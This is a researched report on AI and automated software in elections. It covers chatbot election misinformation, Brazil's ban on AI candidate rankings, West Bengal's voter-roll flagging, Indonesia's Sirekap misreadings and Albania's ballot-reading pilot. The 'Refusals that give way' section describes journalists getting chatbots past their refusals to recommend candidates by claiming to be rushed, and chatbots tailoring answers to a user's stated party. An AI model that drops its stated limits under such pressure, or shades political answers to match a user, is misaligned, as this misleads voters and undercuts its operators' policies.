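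Democracy Works employs researchers who compile and update data on thousands of elections a year. Its *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* argues that chatbots should take answers from this live database because election rules can change after a model is trained. Democracy Works has a commercial or at least an institutional interest in this argument, but the errors in Arizona and Minnesota support it. In Minnesota, models often gave an old rule about who could witness an absentee ballot, which the state had changed in 2024.

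Routing works only if the system detects when it needs the data. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and the model had probably not searched at all for these. The Utah example suggests that a system might also fetch the right record for a direct question but miss it when the same issue is part of a broader question. In an answer of this kind that NPR saw, Claude was asked for the election date in a Michigan district and how to vote. It gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

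The June test may not fully reflect the partnerships with Democracy Works, so it cannot show how much they help. A fair trial would ask the consumer apps the same questions with the routing on and off. The arrangements concentrate on major national elections, but voters are likely to find less information elsewhere about smaller ones, such as a school board election in an odd year. They also make many voters depend on a few suppliers, whose mistakes would spread to every chatbot that uses those suppliers.

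Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies before the midterms on how their chatbots should handle elections. Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, did not, and Meta's policy does not mention its chatbot.

### Refusals that give way

Whom to vote for, unlike how to vote, depends on what the voter cares about, so a chatbot could describe every candidate correctly and still give bad advice.

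NPR journalists posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York's elections. All five declined at first. The journalists then said they were in a hurry and made requests such as for the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI each produced a list, but Gemini did not. IFPG's researchers call declining and then answering a "leaky refusal".

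Whether such a list counts as voting advice is debatable. The user chose the criterion, and which candidate is furthest to the left on abortion is partly a factual question. A newspaper's comparison table would serve the same purpose. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center thinks chatbots should not recommend anyone, but should explain where all the candidates stand and show their sources. Voters could then make the comparison themselves and see which facts it depends on, whereas a bare list of names shows them neither the facts nor the judgement behind it.

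Tactical advice requires a forecast as well as that judgement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the primary election for mayor. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman, a council member. But a vote helps to keep Pratt out only if it goes to the rival competing with him for a place. If Bass was sure of a place, that rival was Raman, and a vote for Bass would not have helped. Bass and Raman both advanced.

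Chatbots' answers also depend on who is asking. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 16 million responses during the 2024 US campaign and found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed the models' answers to varying degrees. Voters want some tailoring in advice, but it becomes a problem when the chatbot infers a whole set of opinions from a label, as simulated respondents do.

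Campaigns now try to influence chatbots' answers by writing web pages for them to repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. IFPG found that chatbots commonly cited betting markets when users asked who was winning a race.

### Matching voters to parties

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Erikson reports that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and ignored the middle ground. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, it found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about local parties.

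Dutch voters, like those in many countries, can use an online voting guide instead. Guides such as Vote Compass and EU&I ask users for their views on a series of policy statements and compare the answers with the parties' positions by a fixed formula. Suppose a guide uses three statements and a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
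| Cap rents | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Build more roads | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Spend more on defence | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If a voting guide compares a voter with two parties on three statements, Party A might match the voter exactly on two and differ by three points on the third, while Party B differs by one point on each. A guide that counts exact matches favors A by two to none. One that adds up the squared differences favors B, whose distance is 3 to A's 9. The choice of formula decides the result, and the choice of statements can too, so using arithmetic does not make a guide neutral. But if its makers publish the formula and the parties' positions, a party that thinks it has been misplaced can point to the exact number it disputes. A chatbot's recommendation offers nothing comparable to check, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

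Chatbots have one advantage over voting guides. Erikson notes that the guides mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar issue at whatever level the user needs. A voting guide could use a chatbot to explain its statements and a published formula to do the matching. The chatbot's explanations could still introduce bias, but the final calculation would not.

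### Brazil's ban

Brazil has gone further than warning voters by restricting what AI systems can tell them. Its Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral), which runs elections and makes the rules for them, unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* on 2 March 2026. One paragraph bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, "even if the user asks". It also bars them from expressing opinions, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone, directly or indirectly.

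Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rules, said they were meant to prevent algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. The court's president, Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of October's election, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). Erikson cites a study that gives this concern some support, in which some Canadians and Americans changed their planned vote after talking to chatbots. However, those chatbots had been instructed to argue for a party, which is different from answering a voter's question.

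The ban had little visible effect at first. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro asked seven chatbots the same kinds of questions in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI's share rose from 0% to 100% and Claude's from 17% to 55%, while DeepSeek's fell from 73% to 36%. Each chatbot answered only about a dozen prompts, so one answer could change its share by eight or nine percentage points. Meta also replaced its chatbot's underlying model in April, which may explain the jump better than any response to the ban.

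The institute counted any ranking as a violation, whatever the criterion, because courts have not yet settled what the rule covers. On that reading, a chatbot breaks the law even if it declines to name the best candidate and only lists the contenders by their standing in the polls, as Brazilian newspapers do every week. Still, the strict reading has some merit, because the chatbots' lists rarely included candidates from small parties, and a voter who relied on them might never learn that those candidates were standing.

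In August, a study by the campaign group Ekō again found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommending candidates, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). The resolution banning such advice requires companies to draw up compliance plans with measurable indicators, but it sets no specific fine for breaking the ban. The court is not publicly known to have penalised any chatbot company under the ban before the October vote.

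Erikson thinks a blanket ban gives up too much, because a chatbot's advice could help people who would never read a manifesto. She would require companies to adopt policies on voting advice, submit to independent audits and disclose political advertising. An audit needs a standard of good advice, which is hard to set when nobody can say how a person ought to vote. One workable test would be to write a voter profile from each party's programme and count how often the chatbot recommends that party. With 15 parties and equal numbers of profiles, each party should come first about 7% of the time, and a chatbot that kept recommending the same two parties would fail.

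## What happens when software decides whose right to vote is in doubt?

When an election office's own software marks a voter's record as doubtful, the voter has to prove a right that he or she already had. That is harder to recover from than a wrong deadline from a chatbot, which the voter can still check with the election office. In December 2025, software flagged 13.1 million of the 76.6 million voters on West Bengal's roll. By the state election the following April, about 2.7 million people had lost their place on the roll after being flagged and having a hearing. Nobody knows how many of them were ineligible. Tribunals have decided only a small fraction of the appeals, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the flags were lawful.

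### From paper rolls to a database

The Election Commission of India began its Special Intensive Revision in the state of Bihar in June 2025. People who were not on Bihar's 2003 voter roll had to prove their eligibility with documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the list of acceptable documents at first left out the voter card and Aadhaar, the national identity number. That September the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to accept Aadhaar.

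When the revision reached West Bengal and 11 other states and territories later that year, the Commission offered voters a shortcut called mapping. Anyone who could link themselves or a relative to the roll from the last intensive revision, which in West Bengal dated from 2002, would not need to show documents. The Reporters' Collective describe how this worked:

1. Computers converted the 2002 lists, most of them in Bengali, from page images into tables of text.
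2. Software turned the Bengali names into English spellings.
3. Voters named themselves or a relative from the old list on a form, and local officers typed the details into the Commission's database.
4. Software compared the two records and flagged any that did not fit together.

At the fourth step, a mistake made in any of the first three looks the same as a false claim by the voter. A senior state official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the digitised lists, and that they might be 95% or 60% accurate. Even if the computer read each field correctly 95% of the time, a record with four fields would have a 19% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^4).

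Some errors came to light quickly. On 29 December the state's chief electoral officer told district officials that faulty conversion had left some voters "unmapped" even though they or their relatives were on the paper roll. Local staff could then check the paper roll and tell those voters they did not need to come in. Prabal's *SIR row* calls the officer's statement a rare admission by the Commission.

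### The "logical discrepancy" tests

About three million West Bengal voters had no link to the 2002 roll. The Commission then ran further tests on the much larger group who did have a link, and called any mismatch a "logical discrepancy". The Reporters' Collective lists five tests, and for most of them The Wire gives the number of voters who failed. The father's name was mismatched for 8.5 million voters (85 lakh in Indian sources, where one lakh is 100,000).

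| What triggered a flag | Voters (millions) | How an eligible voter could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The relative's name differs from the old roll | 8.5 (fathers only) | One record has "Md" and the other "Mohammed" |
| More than six voters link themselves to one ancestor | 2.4 | The family is large |
| The voter's sex does not fit the record | 1.3 | A clerk made a mistake |
| A parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | 1.1 (under 15 only) | The mother was very young, or the computer misread an age |
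| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | No figure | Two generations had children early |

Hindustan Times' *Top court flags 'logical discrepancy' in West Bengal voter roll revision* lists seven types of discrepancy. It splits the parental age test in two, puts the upper limit at 50 years, and adds voters over 45 who were missing from the 2002 roll (1.9 million people, according to The Wire). The accounts may differ because the Commission kept changing the software during the revision. In October 2026, a lawyer for the petitioners told the Supreme Court that the Commission had still not defined the category, according to National Herald's *'Logical discrepancies' not upheld yet by Supreme Court*.

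The test for large families shows how much can depend on where a limit is set. The Commission had found some absurd records, including two people on the old roll who appeared to have more than 200 children each, according to a news report in the library of Kerala Law Academy (2026). But The Wire, citing the Commission's figures, reports that only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, and only 50 of those had more than 20. Fewer than 200,000 voters can have been linked to these people. A limit of ten would therefore have flagged every absurd case and spared about nine in ten of the 2.4 million voters whom the limit of six flagged.

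The parental age test flagged Amartya Sen, the Nobel Prize-winning economist, because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than him. The Wire suggests that the computer had misread a Bengali 4, which looks like an 8. The Commission corrected his record, but about 1.1 million voters had failed the same test, and most of them could not expect newspapers to cover their cases.

### Rules, character recognition and "AI"

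The published tests are fixed rules, although Rediff's *Legality of 'logical discrepancy' in voter rolls not decided* (2026) calls the Commission's system, ERONet, an "AI and tech platform". If the system used machine learning, it was probably to convert the old lists into text. The Tribune reported that Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, claimed AI tools had digitised the lists badly. The Commission has not disclosed which character recognition software it used, so outsiders cannot confirm her claim or measure the errors.

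Officials did use the term "AI" for a separate tool that would compare voters' photographs to find people who had registered more than once. Rediff's *Poll panel to 'verify' Bengal voters with AI help* (2025) reported in November that officials planned to introduce it.

Since 2018, the Commission had also owned a program that used machine learning to find duplicate entries. It told the Supreme Court in November 2025 that the program's accuracy was "variable", that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates, and that it had last used the program in 2023. Within weeks, it was relying on new software that it had not tested. But without the duplicate finder, some real duplicates stayed on the roll. The Reporters' Collective found 1.4 million suspected cases of people with two or more voter cards on Bihar's revised list, and confirmed several on the ground. A local officer sees the roll for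 only one area and cannot spot a person who has also registered in another state, so some computer matching is hard to avoid.

### Notices, hearings and deletions

By 2 January the Commission seemed to be reducing the problem. The number of flagged voters in West Bengal had fallen from 13.1 million to 9.5 million, partly because local staff were allowed to ignore minor errors. No report explained how the 3.6 million voters who were no longer flagged had been cleared. Officials told the press that only 2.4 million people would receive a notice.

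Then the numbers rose again, probably because the Commission added new criteria to the software. On 19 January the Supreme Court of India (2026) put the number of people in the discrepancy category at about 13.6 million. Five days later, officials had prepared more than 15 million notices, including those for unmapped voters, and delivered 9.54 million of them. With three weeks left before the deadline, only three million people had attended a hearing.

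Registration officers had only seconds to consider each notice, although the Commission assured the Court that they signed after "application of mind". One officer in Kolkata told The Reporters' Collective that his office was mostly signing 4,000 a day. A senior official said officers used the software to print all the notices for an area at once.

Workload was only part of the reason. One booth-level officer, who handles a single polling area, said half the people summoned in his booth could have stayed home had he been allowed to choose. Another sent a notice for every discrepancy, even one of a single syllable, because he would "not risk it". An officer who drops a flag may have to answer for it if the voter is ineligible, but faces no consequences for sending an unnecessary notice. The Commission had also given staff no written guidance on what evidence would settle a case.

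By late February roughly half the flagged voters had cleared their names at hearings, but about six million cases remained. The Supreme Court of India (2026) blamed a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government, and handed these cases to judicial officers. About 700 officers dealt with the six million cases in six weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea*. Even if they worked eight hours a day without a day off, they would have had a little over two minutes per case on average.

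| Stage | People (millions) |
|---|---|
| Roll before the revision | 76.6 |
| Flagged for discrepancies, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 |
| Flagged for discrepancies, 2 January 2026 | 9.5 |
| Discrepancy category in the Court's order, 19 January | 13.6 |
| Cases for the judicial officers, from late February | About 6 |
| Reinstated by the judicial officers | 3.2 |
| Still off the roll after their decisions | 2.7 |

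The 2.7 million are among the 9.1 million deletions that Grover (2026), in *4 tests, 1 question*, counts in the whole revision. In December, before any hearings, the Commission removed 5.82 million people it listed as absent, moved, dead or duplicate, and it removed another 0.55 million between the draft roll and the final one. Those 6.4 million were not removed through the discrepancy process, so it is wrong to attribute all 9.1 million deletions to the flags, let alone to AI.

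### Why most flags fall on eligible voters

A test can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1% of a million voters are ineligible, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else:

- 10,000 voters are ineligible, and the test flags 9,000 of them.
- 990,000 voters are eligible, and the test flags 99,000 of them.
- Of the 108,000 people it flags, about 8% are ineligible.

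Because most voters are eligible, the share of flagged voters who are actually ineligible depends mostly on how often the software wrongly flags eligible ones. Cutting that error rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share from 8% to 48%, while catching all ineligible voters instead of 90% would barely change it.

Hearings are supposed to clear voters who were flagged by mistake, but they can also remove eligible voters. If officials judge 95% of the 108,000 cases correctly, they will remove 8,550 ineligible voters and 4,950 eligible ones, so more than a third of the removals will be wrong. With two minutes for each case, officials would probably be less accurate than that.

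West Bengal's true error rates are unknown, but the totals limit how accurate the flags could have been. Of about 13.6 million people in the discrepancy category in January, 2.7 million ended up off the roll. About four in five flags therefore didn't lead to removal, and some of the removals may have been wrong too. That might be tolerable if voters could resolve a flag with a phone call, but in West Bengal a flag could cost them a day's wages.

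The two kinds of error also affect different people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that wrongly keeping a name on the roll creates an opportunity for fraud, while wrongly removing one takes away somebody's vote. A duplicate entry does no harm unless someone uses it, but a wrongful deletion does harm on election day even if nobody does anything further.

### Uneven effects by religion, tribe and sex

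Muslims make up about 27% of West Bengal's population. They account for about 1.7 million (63%) of the 2.7 million people whom the judicial officers left off the roll, according to Outlook India's *How Does SIR Impact Bengal's Muslim-Majority Constituencies?*. Their share of all 9.1 million deletions was 34% (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). These figures imply that Muslims made up only about 22% of the other 6.4 million deletions, less than their share of the population. The imbalance therefore comes from the discrepancy process. The India Forum's *How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal's Election* (2026) found the same pattern by constituency. As the Muslim share of the population rose, routine deletions fell and deletions after adjudication increased.

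The most detailed evidence comes from the fact-checking site Alt News, which digitised 1.28 million voter records from six constituencies. In late February 42% of Muslim voters there were awaiting adjudication, compared with 3.5% of Hindus. In Manikchak, where the two communities are almost equal in size, 97% of the people awaiting adjudication were Muslim. The six constituencies were not a random sample. Alt News also had to estimate each voter's religion, but classification errors could hardly produce a gap that wide.

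Uniform rules could produce much of this gap without anyone intending it. Many Muslims in West Bengal have no fixed family name and use "Sheikh" and "Sk", or "Rahman" and "Rehman", interchangeably. The limit of six relatives affected voters most in districts with many Muslims (a correlation of 0.80, according to The Wire). But the software may not account for the whole difference. In Samserganj, 55% of Muslim voters were awaiting adjudication, compared with 11% in Baharampur, in the same district. These cases remained after officials had held hearings, so the figures combine the software's errors with human decisions. Only the Commission has the records that could separate the two.

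Tribal communities had similar trouble with names. Many Oraon people spell their surname "Xalxo", but the software turned the Bengali version into "Khalkho" and flagged the difference. Districts with larger tribal populations also had more voters who failed the test for young parents. Hindus were affected too. In areas with many Matuas, a Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh, nearly one voter in ten had no link to the 2002 roll.

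The evidence on women is harder to interpret. BehanBox (2026) reports that 6.2 million women had been deleted or were under adjudication, making up 61.8% of all such voters. That would put the total at about ten million, which does not match the 9.1 million deletions. A bias against women would be unsurprising, since many change their name or move when they marry, and so are harder to connect to a parent's old record. Any such bias will also be harder to measure in future, because the Commission stopped giving voters' sex in the lists of suspect voters it published in later phases, according to The Reporters' Collective.

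### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that a flag only gave the voter an opportunity to establish eligibility with documents and was not a deletion, according to ThePrint. This describes the procedure accurately, and a flag did not settle the outcome, since judicial officers reinstated 3.2 million people. The Commission also had good reason to revise the roll, from which it removed the names of 2.4 million dead voters, according to Grover's figures.

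The defence is weaker for people who could not clear their names in time. The Congress party's candidate in Farakka had to go to the Supreme Court because a flag had stopped him from filing his nomination. A tribunal eventually found an inconsistency in his father's details but no valid reason to keep him off the roll. Alt News also describes a retired air force officer, on the roll since 2002, who lost his place without a formal hearing or an explanation. Cases that reach the press are not typical, but they show that an eligible voter can have an inconsistent record.

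The Commission's lawyer said officers had instructions not to send notices over spelling differences. The Wire documented several notices based only on an abbreviation, such as "Md" for "Mohammed". Both accounts can be true if officers printed the notices in bulk despite the instruction.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

The judges have been sceptical in their remarks. In January they asked how a 15-year age gap between a mother and son could be a discrepancy, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi pointed out that child marriages occur in India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Display 1.25 cr Voter Names In 'Discrepancies' List*. They ordered the Commission to display the flagged names in local offices. In April they questioned why the Commission had used the category in West Bengal but not in Bihar. They still would not let people with pending appeals vote, as Scroll's *Bengal* reports.

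On 27 May 2026 the Court upheld the revision in Bihar. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*, the Court held that the Commission had the power to order the revision, that its aim was legitimate, and that its methods were proportionate. Voters on an existing roll are presumed eligible, but the Commission may check whether they are. The Commission's lawyers later argued that this judgment had approved every stage of the process. In October Justice Bagchi rejected that reading because the Bihar revision had no discrepancy category.

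Both sides in the West Bengal case can use the Bihar ruling. The judges confirmed that the Commission may question existing voters, but they also held that proportionality depends on how an exercise is carried out, and they relied on the safeguards added in Bihar. Bulk notices, hearings of a few minutes and appeals that outlast the election would be hard to present as equivalent safeguards.

### Appeals after the election

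People rejected by the judicial officers could appeal to 19 tribunals led by retired judges, but these were not fully working in time for the vote. By August the tribunals had 3.8 million appeals. Chatterjee reports in *West Bengal SIR*, citing an official reply to an information request, that they had decided 82,782 by 7 August and that 91% of those decisions resulted in the voter's inclusion.

That may be weaker evidence that the deletions were wrong than it looks, because only 2.2 million of the appeals came from excluded voters. State election officials filed the other 1.6 million against people whom the judicial officers had cleared. When such an appeal fails, the voter also counts as included. Hindustan Times reports that the tribunals had disposed of 81,242 of the officials' appeals. A lawyer told the Court in November that the tribunals had made just over 100,000 decisions in total.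 If both figures are right, most of the decisions so far may concern people who were already on the roll. The lawyer said that 93% of decisions favoured deleted voters, but the available figures are not enough to check this.

Even a reliable success rate for the first deleted voters to be heard might not apply to the rest, because tribunals may have started with the clearest or most urgent cases. According to Saxena (2026) in *West Bengal SIR*, the Court told the tribunals on 23 November to hear excluded voters' appeals before officials' appeals. The Court also asked for more tribunals. At the pace of the first eight months, the tribunals would take decades to decide the 3.8 million appeals.

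### Did the deletions change the election result?

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally, won 207 of West Bengal's 294 seats, and the Trinamool Congress, which had governed the state, won 80. Grover compared the deletions in each seat with the BJP's winning margin and with the change in the margin since 2021:

| Deletions counted | Compared with | BJP seats where deletions were larger |
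|---|---|---|
| All except deaths | Winning margin | 82 |
| All except deaths | Change since 2021 | 12 |
| After adjudication only | Winning margin | 26 |
| After adjudication only | Change since 2021 | 1 |

Comparing deletions with the winning margin is more useful, because deleted voters would have had to overcome that margin to change the result. The comparison also puts a firm limit on the effect of the adjudicated deletions. If the BJP had lost all 26 of those seats, it would still have had 181, well above the 148 needed for a majority. Those deletions alone therefore did not decide who governs West Bengal, though they may have changed the result in some constituencies.

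The effect of all the deletions is less certain. The India Forum ran two simulations of an election without the revision. In one, every deleted voter supported the runner-up and every newly added voter had supported the winner, which gave Trinamool a majority with about 172 seats. The other divided the deleted voters between parties according to the 2021 results and left the BJP with 166 seats. Even this more cautious simulation probably favours Trinamool, because it assumes the deleted voters had not changed their minds since 2021, when Trinamool won. Both simulations also put dead voters back on the roll.

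However, NDTV examined five seats where deletions had been especially heavy and found that Trinamool won all of them. The Caravan's *Control All, Delete* cites the political scientist Gilles Verniers, who argues that the revision makes it impossible to draw any definite conclusion about the result. He is right about close seats, since nobody knows how the people missing from the rolls would have voted.

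### Crosscheck and SAVE in the United States

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, which Kansas ran until 2019, used simple software to look for people registered in two American states by comparing names and dates of birth. Among millions of records, many different people share both. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimates that at most about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. If states had deleted the older of two matching registrations, as one suggestion proposed, they could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote they prevented.

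SAVE is a federal service that agencies have long used to check immigration status before granting benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration let states upload voter lists in bulk and search them by Social Security number. Texas checked more than 18 million registrations and announced in October that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or about 0.015%. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship to another state agency. In February 2026 ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that SAVE had wrongly flagged voters in several states, often people who had become citizens after the government created their records.

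SAVE also compares records, and it can make such mistakes without machine learning. The main difference from West Bengal is scale. A county with a hundred flags can look up each person before writing to anyone, which a registration officer with 4,000 notices a day cannot do. But if a Texas county skips this step, it can cancel the registration of an eligible voter who misses its letter and does not reply within 30 days.

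## Can AI read and count votes?

Software can now correctly read most handwritten totals on tally forms and marks on ballot papers, but it also makes mistakes that a clerk rarely would, such as reading 84 votes as 884. Such mistakes did not change the official results in Indonesia in 2024 or Albania in 2025, because people counted the same votes by hand. But Indonesia's election commission published the wrong figures on its website, and they contributed to allegations of fraud for weeks before the official result came out.

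### How Sirekap works

Indonesia voted for a president and several legislatures on 14 February 2024. The official count takes weeks, so the General Elections Commission (KPU) used a system called Sirekap to publish early figures from 823,236 polling stations. In 2019 people had typed in such figures. Sirekap delegated the reading to software:

1. Polling staff count the paper ballots by hand and write each candidate's total on a large paper form.
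2. One of them photographs the form with a phone registered with the commission.
3. Character recognition in a phone app converts the handwritten digits into numbers.
4. The photograph and the numbers go to a public website, where anyone can compare them.
5. Separately, officials take the paper forms to a subdistrict meeting and add up the totals in front of party witnesses. Regency or city, provincial and national officials then add up the results in turn.

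Only the manual tally in the last step has legal force. According to a ruling by DKPP (2024), the council that disciplines Indonesian election officials, the commission said its rules require officials to correct Sirekap from the official paper record when the two differ.

The two processes are connected, however. One of the commission's IT managers testified that Sirekap also supplies the initial data for the official tally, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). Officials who start from a number on a screen may overlook a small error in it, even with the paper form in front of them. Party witnesses are the main protection against this, and Sirekap helped them by giving each one a digital copy of the form, replacing the copies that staff used to write by hand.

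### How 84 votes became 884

Some of the misreadings were extreme. The Cianjur figures come from *KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data* (Reliubun, 2024), and the others come from DKPP's ruling.

| Polling station in | Votes on the paper form | Votes on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Cianjur | 84 | 884 |
| Cianjur (same station) | 17 | 817 |
| Cianjur (same station) | 112 | 222 |
| Gorontalo | 39 | 839 |
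| Deli Serdang | 130 | 830 |
| Malang | 136 | 136,188 |
| East Jakarta | 74 | 748 |
| Lhokseumawe | 173 | 73 |

In four of these cases, an 8 appeared in the hundreds place where the form had a 1 or no digit. The software probably mistook a mark or blemish there for an 8, but this is inferred from the pattern. A commissioner told Reliubun only that the technology had read the photographs inaccurately.

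Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, an IT professor who testified for the commission, gave the Constitutional Court three reasons for the errors. People write digits differently (some leave the top of a 4 open and others close it), phone cameras vary in quality, and folds in the paper can cause the software to misread numbers. He said the character recognition was supposed to be 99% accurate but had reached at most 93% in practice.

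Without any machine learning, a simple rule blocking results with more votes than a polling station had voters would have stopped the worst errors, including 884, 817 and 136,188. VOI's *KPU Finds Disadvantage Of The 2024 Election Sirekap Data With East Jakarta* describes officials correcting "extreme data", for example 800 votes at a station with 300 registered voters. The rule would have missed the error in Lhokseumawe, where a candidate lost 100 votes. The system could have caught that one, also without machine learning, by comparing the sum of the candidates' votes with the total of valid votes on the same form.

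### Why the error counts differ

Four figures for polling stations with wrong presidential data came out within seven weeks, and the largest is more than 100 times the smallest.

| Date in 2024 | Who counted | Polling stations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Election commission | 2,325 | Known misreadings among the first 358,775 stations to upload |
| 19 February | Election commission | 1,223 | Known misreadings not yet corrected, among 586,646 stations |
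| 27 February | Election commission | 154,541 | Stations whose figures the commission had corrected since 15 February |
| 2 April | JagaSuara, a monitoring group | About 19,000 | Stations where the website did not match the form |

The commission's two lower figures come from successive stages of the same clean-up. VOI's *KPU Chairman Concerning Misinput In Sirekap* (2024) puts the 2,325 at 0.64% of uploads, and VOI's *KPU Says 1,223 TPS Still Wrong Conversion Of Presidential Election Results* (2024) reports that the 1,223 were the cases still waiting for correction. Both figures include only misreadings that people or software had noticed. The commission admitted to DKPP that it could not know about errors the system failed to detect.

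Kisworo's estimate implies far more misreadings. It is unclear whether his 93% accuracy figure refers to digits, numbers or forms. If it refers to numbers, about 20% of forms with totals for three candidates would contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.93^3). That would fit the 154,541 corrected stations reported in VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024), about a quarter of the stations that had uploaded by 19 February. Some of those corrections may have had other causes, but a misreading rate of 0.2% is hard to reconcile with the estimate from the commission's own expert.

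JagaSuara compared the published numbers with the forms. Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024) reports that the commission had corrected 3,075 of the stations where the group found errors and left 16,095 wrong. A later article, Rumah Pemilu's *Sirekap's Evaluation and Recommendations for the 2024 Regional Elections* (2024), suggests that the group had data from about 600,000 stations, so roughly 3% were wrong. JagaSuara may have found far fewer than 154,541 because the commission had already been correcting the data. It also noticed that the corrected errors had been extreme while the remaining ones were fairly small. Hardly anyone will notice if 112 votes become 122, whereas people report errors like 884 votes at a small polling station.

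According to JagaSuara's figures, the errors gave Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, fewer extra votes than either of his rivals, although many Indonesians suspected that they were meant to help him. The errors added a net 142,475 votes to his total on the website, and he won by more than 55 million. Ganjar Pranowo gained a net 362,233. JagaSuara announced a net gain of 324,536 for Anies Baswedan, though the gains and losses it listed for him come to 414,536.

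### Who could correct the figures

Polling staff were best placed to spot a misreading because they had just written the number. In the presidential race, however, they could only mark a reading as right or wrong. Corrections had to wait for officials at the regency or city office, and the commission eventually assigned 500 of its own staff to help. It told DKPP that it had locked the presidential figures to protect their "originality".

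DKPP rejected this reason in August 2024 and gave six commissioners a warning. It ruled that the commission should have let polling staff correct the figures in every race and should have made sure the data was accurate before publishing it. Letting staff make corrections is not a complete solution, though, because they could edit the figures in the legislative races and Jakarta Globe's *Technical issues cause discrepancies in vote counting machine data* (2024) still reports errors in those races at 4,167 polling stations. The legislative forms contain many more numbers, so the software had more chances to make mistakes.

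On 13 February, the day before the vote, the commission also received a written warning about mismatched figures from Bawaslu, the agency that supervises Indonesian elections. On 17 February Bawaslu advised the commission to stop displaying vote totals but keep publishing photographs of the forms. The commission did so on 5 March, according to VOI (2024).

Two losing candidates challenged the election result in the Constitutional Court, and Ganjar's petition cited Sirekap. On 22 April the judges rejected his argument because the official result came from the manual tally (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Court Rejects Ganjar-Mahfud's Allegation of Presidential Election Violations*, 2024). But they said that a competent, independent institution must audit Sirekap before the commission uses it again, and that a body independent of the election organisers could perhaps run it. Two government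 agencies had already audited the system. The commission also had an information security certificate, but that kind of certificate covers data protection and does not test whether software can distinguish a 1 from an 8.

Despite the criticism, the KPU kept Sirekap as an aid for the 2024 regional elections. A commissioner promised improvements in September 2024, according to VOI's *KPU Fixs Sirekap For The Accuracy Of The 2024 Regional Head Election* (2024). JagaSuara wanted better training, permission for polling staff to correct data, and a proper channel for public complaints. The KPU could show whether the software has improved by having people read a random sample of 1,000 forms and publishing the error rate. If 20% of forms contained an error, this sample would estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

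### Albania's pilot

Albania has tested software that reads ballots. Five municipalities elected mayors on 9 November 2025 (Iljazaj and Xhaferaj, 2026, *Partial Local Elections in Albania*), and the election commission tried out an image-analysis system in one of them. Counters held each ballot up to a camera, and the software recorded the vote. According to International IDEA's *From pilot to policy*, Albanian law requires a small trial before any wider use of new voting technology, so the system ran in only 3% of polling locations, and staff also counted the same ballots by hand.

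The system did well at first. Then the counters grew tired and started to hurry, and the software counted some ballots twice. International IDEA's *Country Profile* reports that this stopped only when supervisors stood by to make sure counters held each ballot up for long enough. The software also missed valid votes, for instance when a tick was slightly too large. This problem got worse during the night, but International IDEA's two accounts give different reasons. One says that the marks on the ballots faded, and the other says that handling the ballots wore away guide lines on the tables.

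The final output matched the hand count almost 100%. This is encouraging, but the result reflects both the software and the people who kept correcting how it was used. Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If the software counts 20 ballots twice and misses 20 others, the total number of votes will still be right. A fairer test would compare the software's reading of each ballot with a person's.

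Ilirjan Celibashi, head of the election commission, still considers counting the most useful role for AI in elections. He told Euronews Albania, in *Artificial Intelligence in the 2027 Elections*, that it would save time and improve accuracy, though someone would have to show the ballots to a camera. If someone else must watch that person, it is unclear how much work the system would save.

### Software independence

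If the Albanian commission had relied on the camera alone, its protection would have depended on whether anyone could discover a wrong result. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a test for this called software independence. A voting system passes if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

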